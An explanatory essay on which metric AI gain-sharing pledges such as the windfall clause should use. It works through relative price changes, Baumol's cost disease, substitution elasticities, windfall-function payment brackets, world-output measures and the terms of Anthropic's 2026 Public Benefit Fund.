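# Which metric a commitment to share AI gains should use: purchasing power, primary goods or welfare

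## What a pledge to share AI gains promises and where a metric enters

A sharing pledge is a commitment that a company or government makes in advance to give other people part of the gains from artificial intelligence (AI). Such pledges respond to the worry that AI could create a great deal of wealth and leave most of it with the shareholders of a few firms, while other people's wages fall or their jobs disappear. Whoever drafts a pledge has to decide who pays, who receives and when. They also have to choose a metric, the unit in which the pledge states what the payer owes or what recipients must end up with. The choice of metric matters little if all prices move together, but a great deal if AI makes some goods nearly free and leaves others as scarce as before.

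Suppose an AI company promises every household in a city "a fair share" of its gains, and some years later starts paying each one $200 a month. At the time of the promise, a typical household spent $2,000 a month, half on rent and half on services such as tutoring, bookkeeping and legal advice. AI has since cut the cost of those services by 95%, to $50 a month, while rents have doubled. The company points out that $200 now buys four months of services, when it would have bought about six days' worth at the time of the promise. A tenants' association replies that $200 would have covered a fifth of the rent then and covers only a tenth now. Both calculations are correct, and a court could not choose between them based on the words "a fair share" alone.

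### Money, prices and real income

A money amount is a sum in dollars or another currency, with no adjustment for what it buys. The payment in the example is a money amount, so it stays at $200 whatever happens to prices. A relative price is the price of one good measured against the price of another. When the company made its promise, a month's rent cost as much as one monthly bundle of services, and now it costs as much as forty. The disagreement is entirely about this change in relative price, although neither side describes it that way.

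A price index combines many price changes into one number. The simplest kind compares the cost of a fixed basket of goods at two dates. The household's old basket cost $2,000, and at the new prices it costs $2,050 ($2,000 for rent and $50 for services), so the index is 1.025 and prices have risen by 2.5% on average. Real income is money income divided by a price index, and it estimates what an income can buy, in the money of the earlier date. Dividing $200 by 1.025 gives about $195.

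| What $200 a month buys | At the old prices | At the new prices |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | 20% of a month | 10% of a month |
| Services that AI now supplies | 20% of a monthly bundle | 4 monthly bundles |
| The household's old basket | 10.0% of it | 9.8% of it |

An accountant using only the index would therefore report that the payment had kept nearly all its value. The index averages a price that doubled with one that fell by 95%, and the two changes almost cancel.

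### The windfall clause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people. Bostrom argued that anyone who builds such machines should do so only for the benefit of all humanity, and suggested that a company could follow this principle by adopting a "windfall clause". Shareholders would keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, for example a trillion dollars a year, and the rest would go to humanity, in even shares or by some other universal moral standard. States could make a similar agreement about any country whose output passed, say, 90% of the world's. Bostrom offered these proposals as a starting point and accepted that they would need specific requirements that outsiders could verify.

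Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, then part of the University of Oxford, liked the proposal but did little with it for some time because a promise to give profits away might breach company directors' duties to shareholders. Cullen O'Keefe studied the question as an intern there in 2018 and concluded that American corporate law should allow such a contract. O'Keefe recounted this history in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020).

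O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) set out the full proposal in *The Windfall Clause*. They define a windfall clause as a sharing pledge by an AI company that takes effect only if its profits become extremely large. The company signs while profits on that scale are still improbable, so the expected cost is low, and they argue that courts should judge the contract by that expected cost rather than by what the company might eventually owe. In return, the company might gain goodwill, find it easier to hire researchers who care about how AI gains are shared, and face less risk that a government will seize or heavily tax its profits. For the public, the money could support people who lose their work to automation and spread gains that would otherwise go to a small group of shareholders, many in the same few countries.

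### What companies had offered by late 2026

The offers that made news in 2026 were of company shares, and neither of the two best known depends on windfall profits. In October, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a new entity that will receive 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approve, and possibly more as the company grows. Anthropic says the fund might try large donations to traditional nonprofits and "direct distributions to specific populations", and gives disruption in the labour market as one reason for creating it.

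OpenAI's proposal is less definite. In July, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described early talks about a stake for the US government. It reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had argued that the best way to spread the gains from AI is to let the public own part of the company. According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake...*, Altman was also suggesting that other leading AI companies each give 5% to American public investment funds. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reported that the stake would be between 1% and 5% and would seed a Public Wealth Fund to share returns from AI with citizens. These press reports describe a proposal under discussion rather than a pledge. In October, Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in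 *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*, still described the companies as "sketching" plans as they headed for stock market listings.

A percentage of shares is clear, and anyone can check whether a fund holds 5% of a company. But the percentage doesn't determine what the shares will be worth or what a displaced bookkeeper will be able to buy with a payment from the fund. A company could therefore deliver every promised share and still end up in the dispute over the $200.

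### The trigger, the amount owed and the benefit

A pledge can need a metric in three places, and the drafter can use a different one in each. The trigger is the condition that puts the obligation into effect. The amount owed is what the company must then hand over. The benefit is what recipients must receive or end up with.

O'Keefe and colleagues define the trigger relative to gross world product, the total output of the world economy in a year. They treat annual profits of about 1% of gross world product as a windfall, with small payments beginning before profits reach that level. Apple's 2018 profits were roughly 0.06% of gross world product. They deliberately moved away from a money amount, such as Bostrom's trillion dollars, because a profit that looks astonishing today might look modest in a far larger economy. O'Keefe said in the Future of Life Institute interview that what counts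 is the size of the profits relative to the global economy. Another advantage is that the ratio stays the same if all prices double, because profits and world output are both measured in the same year's money.

The amount owed in the 2020 proposal depends on the same measure, because the company gives up a larger share of its profits as they grow relative to gross world product. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they assume world output will be $268 trillion. The company would owe about $488 billion for that year.

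Neither calculation shows how much people would benefit. Spread evenly over ten billion people, $488 billion comes to about $49 each. How much $49 would help depends on prices in 2060, especially for the things poor people need most, and the ratio of profits to world output doesn't measure those prices. The example is also in 2010 dollars, so it already assumes a price index covering fifty years of change, and a different index could give a different figure.

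O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that much about the benefit remains undecided. The broadest aim they consider is to do as much expected good as possible with each dollar, though they note that people disagree about what is good. A narrower aim would be to reduce the specific harms of advanced AI, such as unemployment and inequality. They ask whether states should get equal shares, whether the money should follow population, and whether poorer states should get more or get it sooner, but they don't answer these questions. They write that these goals are "under-defined and open to debate". An earlier, shorter paper by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), also titled *The Windfall Clause*, is likewise more specific about the payment than the benefit. It sets out the payment rates in a table but explains "donate" only "roughly", as using the money to benefit humanity broadly with special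 attention to the downsides of AI.

Other passages in the 2020 report lean towards welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. O'Keefe and colleagues respond to the suggestion that a windfall should simply fund a universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone) by arguing that distributors should stay free to do whatever raises welfare most across the world. They cite the charity evaluator GiveWell, which rated deworming and malaria prevention as more cost-effective than cash grants. They think cash could be part of a distribution plan but should not be all of it.

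Their appendix sketches three bodies that might hand out the money. A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would employ experts to find and finance the projects that do most for global welfare. A Windfall Trust would make every living person, or perhaps every adult, an equal beneficiary. An AI for Good Fund would pay teams to apply AI to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending poverty and hunger. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the three by structure, operation, accountability and usefulness to the company that pays, but the three also differ in how success would be measured. The measure would be welfare for the wellbeing fund, an equal financial claim for the trust, and progress on specified needs for the AI fund.

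A footnote on the wellbeing fund shows how these standards can conflict. The most effective projects are concentrated in the poorest countries, and people elsewhere might object to getting nothing, even if that did the most good. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest setting aside a fixed sum for projects in every country, possibly in proportion to population. They present this as a matter of political feasibility, but it is also a compromise between two metrics, because part of the money would go where it raises welfare most and part would be allocated by population.

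### Three candidates for the metric

People who accept the same moral case for sharing AI gains can still write pledges that use different metrics. In the Future of Life Institute interview, O'Keefe offered a "Rawlsian or Harsanyian" motivation for the clause: people who did not know whether they would live in a rich industrial country or a poor one would want economic gains spread more equally than they are now. John Harsanyi and John Rawls both reasoned about fair rules by imagining people ignorant of their own place in society. Harsanyi held that such people would maximise expected utility, which is a measure of welfare. Rawls held that they would look to the position of the worst off, which he assessed in primary goods.

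Purchasing power is the quantity of goods that a sum of money can buy, found by dividing the sum by a price index. A pledge in this metric might promise each recipient $200 a month at 2026 prices, with the payment rising with the chosen index. The main advantage is that the company can know what it owes and an outsider can check the sum, while recipients decide for themselves what to buy. The company doesn't need to know whether a household wants a larger flat or Fridays off work. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly suggest that cash might avoid some of the accountability and oversight problems of other ways to distribute a windfall.

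Primary goods are the things that, according to Rawls, citizens need whatever their aims in life: rights, opportunities, powers of office, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. Judging a pledge by this metric would mean measuring more than recipients' money. The metric is attractive because people with very different religions and ambitions can agree that these goods matter, and because it includes some that AI could put at risk even while incomes rise. O'Keefe and colleagues fear, for instance, that great concentrations of wealth would bring concentrations of political power, and they concede that their clause shares the profits of advanced AI but not control over it. Under a metric that covers powers and opportunities as well as income, that lack of control would count as a shortfall.

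Welfare is how well a person's life goes. Some writers understand it as the satisfaction of a person's preferences, others as the quality of a person's experiences. It is attractive as a metric because it directly measures what money and opportunities are for. It also reflects how much good the same sum does for different people. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an extra dollar adds more to a poor person's welfare than to a rich person's, which is part of their case for sharing a windfall at all. In the city where each household gets $200 a month, a company bound by a welfare metric would have to find out how people now live, and whether nearly free tutoring and legal advice have made up for the higher rent.

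## How AI changes the prices of goods relative to one another

In the example of the city where each household gets $200 a month, AI makes services 95% cheaper while rents double. The numbers are invented, but economists have studied similar patterns since the 1960s. Some prices can rise without a shortage. For example, a music lesson can become more expensive simply because factory workers have become more productive. Rising land prices need a different explanation because the supply of land hardly changes.

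### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol gave the classic account in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967). He separated activities where output per hour of work keeps growing from those where it barely can. In manufacturing, labour is only a means to the product. Someone buying an air conditioner doesn't care how many hours of work went into it, so the manufacturer can keep cutting them. In teaching and live music, the labour is much of what the customer wants. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of musicians' time, and audiences would be unhappy with any attempt to use less.

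Suppose a factory worker and a music teacher both earn $20 an hour. The factory worker makes ten lamps an hour, so each lamp costs $2 in wages, and an hour's lesson costs as much as ten lamps. New machines then let the worker make twenty lamps an hour, and the factory doubles the wage to $40. A lamp still costs $2 in wages. But the music teacher could now earn $40 in the factory, so a school has to pay about the same to keep its teachers, and the price of a lesson rises to about $40. A lesson now costs as much as about twenty lamps, although the teaching hasn't changed. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

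The relative price would have changed even without the pay rise. If both workers' pay had stayed at $20, a lamp would have fallen to $1 and the lesson would still have cost twenty lamps. In Baumol's model, the cost of the slow-growing good relative to the fast-growing one is (b/a)e^(rt), where a and b are starting outputs per hour in the slow and fast sectors, r is the growth rate of productivity in the fast sector and t is time. The wage cancels out because both sectors pay the same wage. With r at 2% a year, the relative price doubles about every 35 years, whatever the rate of overall inflation.

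If people keep spending the same fraction of their money on each good after prices change, they buy less and less of the good whose productivity grows slowly, relative to the other. Baumol thought this had already happened to hand-worked furniture and large, stately houses. If people instead keep buying the two goods in the same proportion, more and more workers have to move into the slow sector, and growth in the whole economy falls towards zero unless the labour force grows. Baumol predicted that education would keep absorbing money in this way as its costs continued to rise.

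With AI, the most doubtful step is that the school has to match the factory's wage, since this assumes the factory still wants workers. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) argues that firms adopting AI often let workers go. Those workers look for jobs in services that AI affects less, which pushes wages there down. A lesson might then stay at $20 or even fall in price, though it would probably still become more expensive relative to whatever AI produces.

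Athey and Scott Morton add that prices depend on who receives the gains. If the gains stay in the country, richer residents spend more on local services and bid up their prices. If a foreign AI supplier with little competition takes the gains as fees, that extra spending may not happen, but displaced workers still earn lower wages.

### Weak links and the elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily buyers switch to a good when its price falls relative to another good's. If the relative price falls by 1%, buyers take about σ% more of the good relative to the other. When σ is exactly 1, the extra quantity makes up for the lower price and the good keeps its share of spending. As the good gets cheaper, its share shrinks if σ is below 1 and grows if σ is above 1.

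In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones used this idea to build Baumol's cost disease into a model of AI. Output in the model comes from many tasks, and σ between them is below 1. People do each task until machines take it over. The automated tasks' share of spending rises as machines take over more tasks, and falls as the tasks they already do get cheaper. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, so people eventually do almost none of them. Workers still end up with about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks they do are essential and everything else has become so cheap.

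Economists call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In the model in Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, even unlimited output of every other task would leave total output limited by the one that lagged. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, drawing on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines. They also point to computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers rose only from around 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. The price of computing fell so much that its share declined despite the vast increase in quantity, as a σ below 1 would imply.

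That is good evidence about production, but it isn't enough to predict what households will do. A drafter can't infer from a σ of 0.3 between the tasks in a business how readily a family would accept a smaller flat in exchange for more tutoring. The family's σ could be lower than 0.3 or well above 1.

Weak links could also slow the fall in the price of AI itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a case in which automated AI researchers become cheaper to run but learn new kinds of tasks too slowly. Tasks that only people can do then take up a growing share of research costs, and progress slows.

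### What prices have done so far

So far there is little sign of such a slowdown. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. At that 13-fold annual rate, the price halves roughly every three months, whereas Baumol's 2% gap took 35 years to double a relative price.

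The rate varies widely. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. The decline is fastest just after AI reaches a new level of performance, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) vary even more, from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to a thousandfold at some levels of performance. Economists usually worry, with figures like these, that sellers may be setting prices below cost. Nils H. Lehr raised this concern in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, suggesting that the curve would be flatter if it included AI companies' losses.

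The price of a service can fall much less than the cost of the AI used to provide it. Suppose AI takes over nine tenths of a bookkeeper's work, but the bookkeeper still has to check and sign the accounts. If the bookkeeper's hourly pay stayed the same, the service would still cost a tenth of what it did before, even if the AI were free. A 725-fold fall in the cost of AI would therefore cut the price of bookkeeping at most tenfold. The price might fall even less if the AI supplier has enough market power to keep its fees high, as Athey and Scott Morton warn.

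Consumer prices were diverging long before today's AI. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index, televisions and computers of a given quality have become far cheaper since 2000, while hospital care, child care, college tuition and rents have risen faster than prices in general. Baumol's mechanism fits care and tuition well but rents less well, because his model left out every cost except labour, and a tenant in a crowded city is also paying for the location.

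AI has also made some of its own inputs harder to get. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a page of summaries from late 2026, describes chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand that still exceeds supply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If falling prices caused that increase, it is weak evidence that σ for AI services is above 1, the opposite of what the history of computers suggests. The evidence is weak because it comes from one fast-growing company, and because spending on computers also rose as a share of income in the late 1990s, when many firms were buying them in quantity for the first time.

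### Three ways the divide could fall

Forecasters disagree mainly about which goods will become cheap. The most cautious expect AI to make only mental work cheap. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts abundant digital services and analysis by the end of the decade, but proportionally less progress in the physical side of scientific research. *AI and the Economy* (2026) makes a similar distinction for the economy in general, between information, design and prediction, which become cheap, and land, energy and human time, which remain limited. Tutoring, legal advice and software would then cost very little, while meals, plumbing and a nurse's visit would cost about the same as before or more. People who spend most of their income on food and rent would gain the least.

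Robots could extend the fall in prices to physical work. Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, considers machines that can do every task a person can, with AI handling the mental tasks and AI with advanced robots handling the physical ones. Cooking, building and much of nursing would then become cheap too. Robots could put up a building for very little, but they couldn't add land near the city centre. Rents might therefore fall on the outskirts but not downtown.

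The dispute over robots is largely about timing. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, US growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If AI makes the whole economy improve as fast as the computer industry has, simulated output rises towards infinity, but not until around 2060, because the last weak links must be eliminated first. AI researchers and company heads tend to expect large effects much sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to how much importance each side gives to weak links.

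Other economists focus on where people will spend the money they save. If nearly everything is cheap, households may spend much more of their income on land and on status goods, which people value partly because others can't have them; a flat on the best street is an example of both. The World Economic Forum's *The surprising link between technology and the price of land* (2014) reports that in many rich countries, housing and commercial property accounted for most of the growth in wealth relative to income over the previous forty years. Two of Britain's five richest families were headed by aristocrats whose ancestors had owned the fields that London grew over.

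Human company could become expensive for the same reason. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a discussion with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell about artificial general intelligence, considers scenarios that differ in what stays scarce. One possibility is a "relational sector" of services that people value because a person provides them. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* similarly argues that the owners of robots need not end up with nearly all income, because some goods are "human-intrinsic", meaning that a machine can't supply them however capable it is. But Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* describes how income from capital could outgrow wages indefinitely if extra machines keep adding value without extra workers. Capital owners would then be the ones bidding for the best land.

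Whether cheap AI drives up the price of land depends on how much people spend on AI-made goods once they are cheap. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy with an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and a general resource that people can consume directly or use to make the automated good. Total rent on the land equals (β/γ)(M − qX), where M is the economy's stock of the general resource, qX is total spending on the automated good, and β/γ is how much people spend on land for each dollar of the general resource they consume directly.

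If M is 100 and β/γ is 1, land earns 50 when people spend 50 on automated goods. If AI makes those goods cheaper and spending on them drops to 20, land earns 80, because people have more left over to compete for it. If people instead buy so much more that spending rises to 70, land earns 30. In Song's simulations, the price of land rises, stays the same or falls depending on how quickly people tire of having more of the automated good.

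A sharing pledge can change the price of land. Song shows that transferring money from one group to another raises the price of the good in fixed supply if the recipients would spend more of an extra dollar on it than the payers would. If a company paid $200 a month to every household in a city with little room to build, some of the money could therefore go to landlords through higher rents. In Song's model, how much land each person can use depends on both their purchasing power and how much land they own, so tenants would be more exposed to the price increase than homeowners.

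### The example economy

We can compare the metrics using the same numbers in an invented economy with two kinds of goods. Automated goods are goods and services that AI makes much cheaper. Scarce goods are those whose supply AI does little to expand, such as well-located land. At the start, one unit of either costs 1. A household with an income of 100 spends half on each kind, so it buys 50 units of each.

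AI lowers the price of automated goods from 1 to 0.1 and raises the price of scarce goods from 1 to 2, while the household's income stays at 100. A unit of scarce goods now costs as much as twenty units of automated goods, up from one. The tenfold fall matches the example of the bookkeeper who still does a tenth of the work, and the doubling matches the example of rents in the city.

To work out how the household now divides its money, assume that its σ is the same at all prices. Economists call such preferences CES, for constant elasticity of substitution. Since the household spent half its money on each good when both prices were 1, the share it spends on automated goods is

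$$s_A = \frac{p_A^{\,1-\sigma}}{p_A^{\,1-\sigma} + p_S^{\,1-\sigma}}$$

where p_A is the price of automated goods and p_S the price of scarce goods. With σ at 0.5, both prices enter as square roots. The square root of 0.1 is 0.316 and that of 2 is 1.414, so the share is 0.316 divided by 1.730, or about 18%. With σ at 1, both terms equal 1 and the share stays at 50%. With σ at 2, the terms are 1/0.1 = 10 and 1/2 = 0.5, and the share is 10 divided by 10.5, or about 95%.

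| | Share spent on automated goods | Units of automated goods | Units of scarce goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| After AI, σ = 0.5 | 18% | 183 | 41 |
| After AI, σ = 1 | 50% | 500 | 25 |
| After AI, σ = 2 | 95% | 952 | 2.4 |

A household with a low σ gains little from extra automated goods. It already has all the tutoring and legal advice it wants but still needs somewhere to live, so it spends 82 of its 100 on scarce goods and gets fewer of them than before. A household with a high σ readily replaces scarce goods with automated ones. For example, its members may have been paying to live near good schools and theatres, and AI now gives them lessons and entertainment they like just as well in a cheap town.

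The household buys fewer scarce goods in all three cases. If the supply of those goods is fixed, other people must be buying what it gives up, presumably people whose incomes have grown, such as shareholders in AI companies. The doubling in the price of scarce goods depends most on such buyers when σ is 2. In that case, if everyone were like this household, spending on automated goods would rise from 50% to 95% of income, and by Song's reasoning the price of scarce goods should fall. It would double only if richer buyers or a growing population pushed it up. The example uses the same two prices in all three cases so that only σ changes.

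The value of σ also affects how much money AI companies have available to share. With σ at 0.5, the household buys more than three times as many automated goods as before but spends 18 on them, down from 50. Nayebi (2025) similarly argues in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* that when σ is below 1 across a whole economy, spending moves towards tasks that AI can't do, which limits the profits available for redistribution.

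Nayebi still calculates that AI would need to be only five or six times as productive as existing automation to pay for a basic income worth 11% of national output. That result depends on the assumption that better AI increases the weight of automated tasks in total output. Nayebi acknowledges that if better AI simply made each machine more productive, AI's contribution would shrink towards zero. AI profits would then shrink as a share of the economy just as households were spending most of their income on scarce goods.

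## Setting the amount a company owes: profits, world output or stock

If AI profits shrink as a share of the economy, a company that has signed a windfall clause may owe very little, because the clause ties the payment to that share. O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "windfall function" for the rule that turns profits into a payment. They give one example and accept that the best function might look very different. Company stock, the unit used in the 2026 offers, can be worth a great deal before a company earns much profit.

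### The windfall function

The function works like income tax. It divides a company's yearly pre-tax profits into brackets and applies each rate only to the profits inside its bracket. The company gives none of its profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of those between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of those above 10%.

For example, a company whose profits equal 2% of gross world product owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world product. It pays 1% of the next 0.9%, which comes to 0.009% of world product, and 20% of the remaining 1%, which adds 0.2%. The total is 0.209% of world product, or about a tenth of the company's profits.

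| Profits, as a share of world product | Amount owed, as a share of world product | Amount owed, as a share of profits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06% (Apple in 2018) | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.009% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 0.209% | 10% |
| 10% | 1.809% | 18% |
| 50% | 21.809% | 44% |

O'Keefe and colleagues compare these rates with what companies already pay. A typical large American company gives about 1% of its profits to charity, and the 20% rate is slightly below the usual corporate tax rate. When they wrote, the state oil company Saudi Aramco was the only company with profits above 0.1% of world product, and they found no company in history with profits above 1%.

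Each higher rate applies only to profits above its threshold, so the company always keeps part of an extra dollar. If the whole payment fell due at a single threshold, a company just below it would have a strong reason to hold down or hide its profits. The 1% bracket raises little money, but it lets the organisations that distribute the money practise while the sums are small. A company that has already made small payments would also find it hard to argue in court that it never meant to be bound.

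The function applies to each company separately, so competition can reduce the total owed. A company that earns 4.5% of world product owes 0.709% of world product, or about $815 billion in a world economy of $115 trillion. If five rivals earn 0.9% each, their combined profits are the same, but each stays below the 20% bracket and together they owe only $46 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of a company and its subsidiaries together, which prevents a company from owing less by splitting itself up on paper but wouldn't affect five independent rivals.

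### Why the amount depends on the size of the economy

O'Keefe and colleagues avoided a fixed sum because growth would make it out of date, and with AI that could happen quickly. Suppose a pledge used Bostrom's trillion dollars a year as its threshold, and the world economy grew by 10% a year from $115 trillion. After about 28 years, a company no larger relative to the economy than Apple was in 2018 would pass the threshold. But tying the amount to world output can cut a payment even when the company's own profits haven't changed. A company that earns $2 trillion in a $115 trillion economy owes about $180 billion. If world output doubles while its profits stay the same, it drops out of the 20% bracket and owes about $18 billion. That seems reasonable if the growth has reached the people the pledge was supposed to help. But if the growth has gone to landowners or to shareholders in other companies,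 a displaced bookkeeper would need as much help as before. In that case, adjusting the amount for growth conflicts with O'Keefe and colleagues' other aim of keeping it in proportion to the problems it addresses.

### Market exchange rates and purchasing power parity

A payment can fall just as far without any growth if the contract uses a different measure of world output. Countries record output in their own currencies, so statisticians have to convert it into dollars to add it up. They can use market exchange rates, the prices at which currencies trade, or purchasing power parity (PPP), which compares what the currencies buy at home.

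Suppose a haircut costs $30 in Chicago and 300 rupees in Jaipur, and a dollar trades for 100 rupees. At the market rate, the haircut in Jaipur adds $3 to world output, although the customer gets much the same thing. A PPP rate based on haircuts alone would be 10 rupees to the dollar, and both haircuts would add $30. Actual PPP rates come from surveys of many prices. They differ from market rates partly because, as Baumol explained, barbers cost more where other workers are highly productive, and haircuts can't be imported.

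Poor countries' output therefore counts for more at PPP, which makes the world total larger. In the mid-2020s, world output is about $115 trillion at market exchange rates and about $200 trillion at PPP, or 74% more. At market exchange rates, the company with $2 trillion in profits owes about $180 billion, as before. At PPP, its profits are exactly 1% of world output, so none of them reach the 20% bracket and it owes $18 billion, which is 90% less.

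The choice of measure matters most near the 1% line. A company with $10 trillion in profits would owe about $1.78 trillion on the first measure and $1.62 trillion on the second, a difference of only 9%. But a company would probably cross the 1% line long before it earned that much, so the first large payment under a windfall clause could easily be disputed.

Market exchange rates work better because a company's profits are in ordinary dollars, and world output should be measured in the same money. But exchange rates fluctuate. If the United States produces $30 trillion of the $115 trillion and the dollar rises by 10% against every other currency, measured world output falls to about $107 trillion. The company with $2 trillion in profits then owes about $195 billion, $15 billion more than before, even though nobody has produced less. A drafter could reduce these swings by averaging exchange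 rates over several years.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the contract name an official source for world output, such as the World Bank. They expect this to leave little room for expensive disputes. But the World Bank publishes totals both at market exchange rates and at purchasing power parity, so the contract must also specify which to use.

### Why cheap AI might never trigger a payment

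Even a perfect measure of world output wouldn't help if AI companies' profits stayed small. In the example economy, the household with σ at 0.5 ends up spending 18% of its income on automated goods. If everyone spent like this household, a single company would need profits equal to about 5.5% of all sales of automated goods to reach 1% of world spending.

If the price of automated goods falls again, from 0.1 to 0.01, while scarce goods still cost 2, the household buys about 660 units of automated goods, up from 183, but spends less than 7% of its income on them. A company would then need to keep about 15% of the sector's sales as profit to reach the same trigger. AI companies' profits could still rise for some years as they take over sales that used to go to bookkeepers and tutors. After that, each fall in price would shrink the market from which they could profit. With σ at 2, households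 spend nearly everything on automated goods, and the trigger is much easier to reach.

Gains that companies pass on as low prices don't count as profit. If a tenant would have paid $200 for legal advice and an AI company charges $5, the tenant gains $195 and the company earns at most $5. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in American business had captured only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948, with most of the rest going to consumers. At that rate, a company's profits would reach 1% of world output only if its innovations were worth nearly half of world output each year. An AI company with few competitors might keep far more than 2%, since Nordhaus's average includes many innovations that rivals quickly copied.

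A company that wanted to do good might even keep its profits low on purpose. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, model a company with a monopoly on an AI that can replace human work. A seller that cares only about profit sets its price so that

$$\frac{P - MC}{P} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

where P is the price, MC is the cost of supplying one more unit, and ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. For a company that also cares about other people's welfare or jobs, Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 on the right with a number M. Concern for customers lowers M, and concern for workers' jobs raises it.

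Suppose each unit costs $1 to supply and ε is 2. The profit-seeking price is then $2. If the company sells 100 units at that price, it makes a $100 profit. With M at a half, the price falls to $1.33, sales rise to 225 units and profit falls to $75. Buyers' total gain, the most they would have been willing to pay minus what they did pay, rises from $200 to $300. Under a pledge to give away 20% of profits, the company would owe $5 less even though its customers gained $100 more.

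Lehr and Restrepo applied the model to 525 jobs in the United States, assuming that AI could do the work at half the cost. A company that valued both profit and welfare would charge less than the profit-seeking price for every job, because the benefit of cheaper output was much larger than the harm from wage losses, which weren't concentrated among low earners. A company concerned mainly with avoiding disruption to jobs would charge more than that price at first. They conclude that AI companies with market power can generally do most for society by not exploiting it. Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

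Their argument is a good reason not to judge a company's generosity by its payments alone. But it doesn't make low prices a substitute for those payments, because a family that spends most of its income on rent might gain much more from a cheque than from cheaper AI.

### Stock and the terms of Anthropic's fund

A share's price depends on the future profits investors expect, so a company can hand over valuable shares long before it earns those profits. Senator Bernie Sanders gave a similar reason for his proposed tax payable in AI companies' shares. According to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*, he told the Senate that the stock is "far more valuable" than the profits.

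A company's stock market value can be high even when its profits are too low for it to owe anything. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that rate. Even if all of that were profit, the company would owe nothing under the illustrative windfall function, which starts at about $115 billion in annual profit. Yet investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion when it listed on the stock market in November.

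Reported profit can also move opposite to the share price. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year but reported a loss of about $80 billion. Nearly all of that loss arose because the company's rising value increased the recorded cost of notes that investors could exchange for shares. A pledge based on profits would need to exclude such items, or a company could owe less because its shares had risen in value.

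The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund already holds its first shares. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) points out that the S-1 Anthropic filed before its listing reports the contribution but doesn't mention the stockholder vote the company had planned. The fund received 846.8 million shares, 5% of the total at the end of June, counting options and similar rights to shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) puts their value on 23 November at about $74 billion, based on a share price of $87.64. They had been worth about $82 billion two trading days earlier, when the stock closed its first day at $97.17.

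Canelakes describes two other sources of Anthropic-related giving. Employees can pledge shares to charity, and the company matches their pledges. The seven founders have pledged 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The founders' pledges aren't legally binding, and the S-1 calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

Anthropic's board can add to the fund as the company grows. In its October announcement, Anthropic described the addition as 2% of its shares for every 50% increase in the company's value above a baseline, but it did not specify whether each 50% is measured from the original baseline or from the last level reached. If the value rose to ten times the baseline, the first reading would allow eighteen additions, and the fund could grow from 5% to 41%. The second reading would allow only five, because each increase would have to be 50% larger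 than the one before, and the fund could grow to 15%.

The S-1 shows that the steps compound, so 15% is the relevant figure. The passage that Token Runner quotes allows the board to add shares each time the price rises "50% above the prior share price milestone", starting from the listing price. The listing price was $83, so the first milestones are $124.50, $186.75 and about $280. A milestone counts only if the price closes above it on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days and the average price over the ten days before the new shares are issued is also above it.

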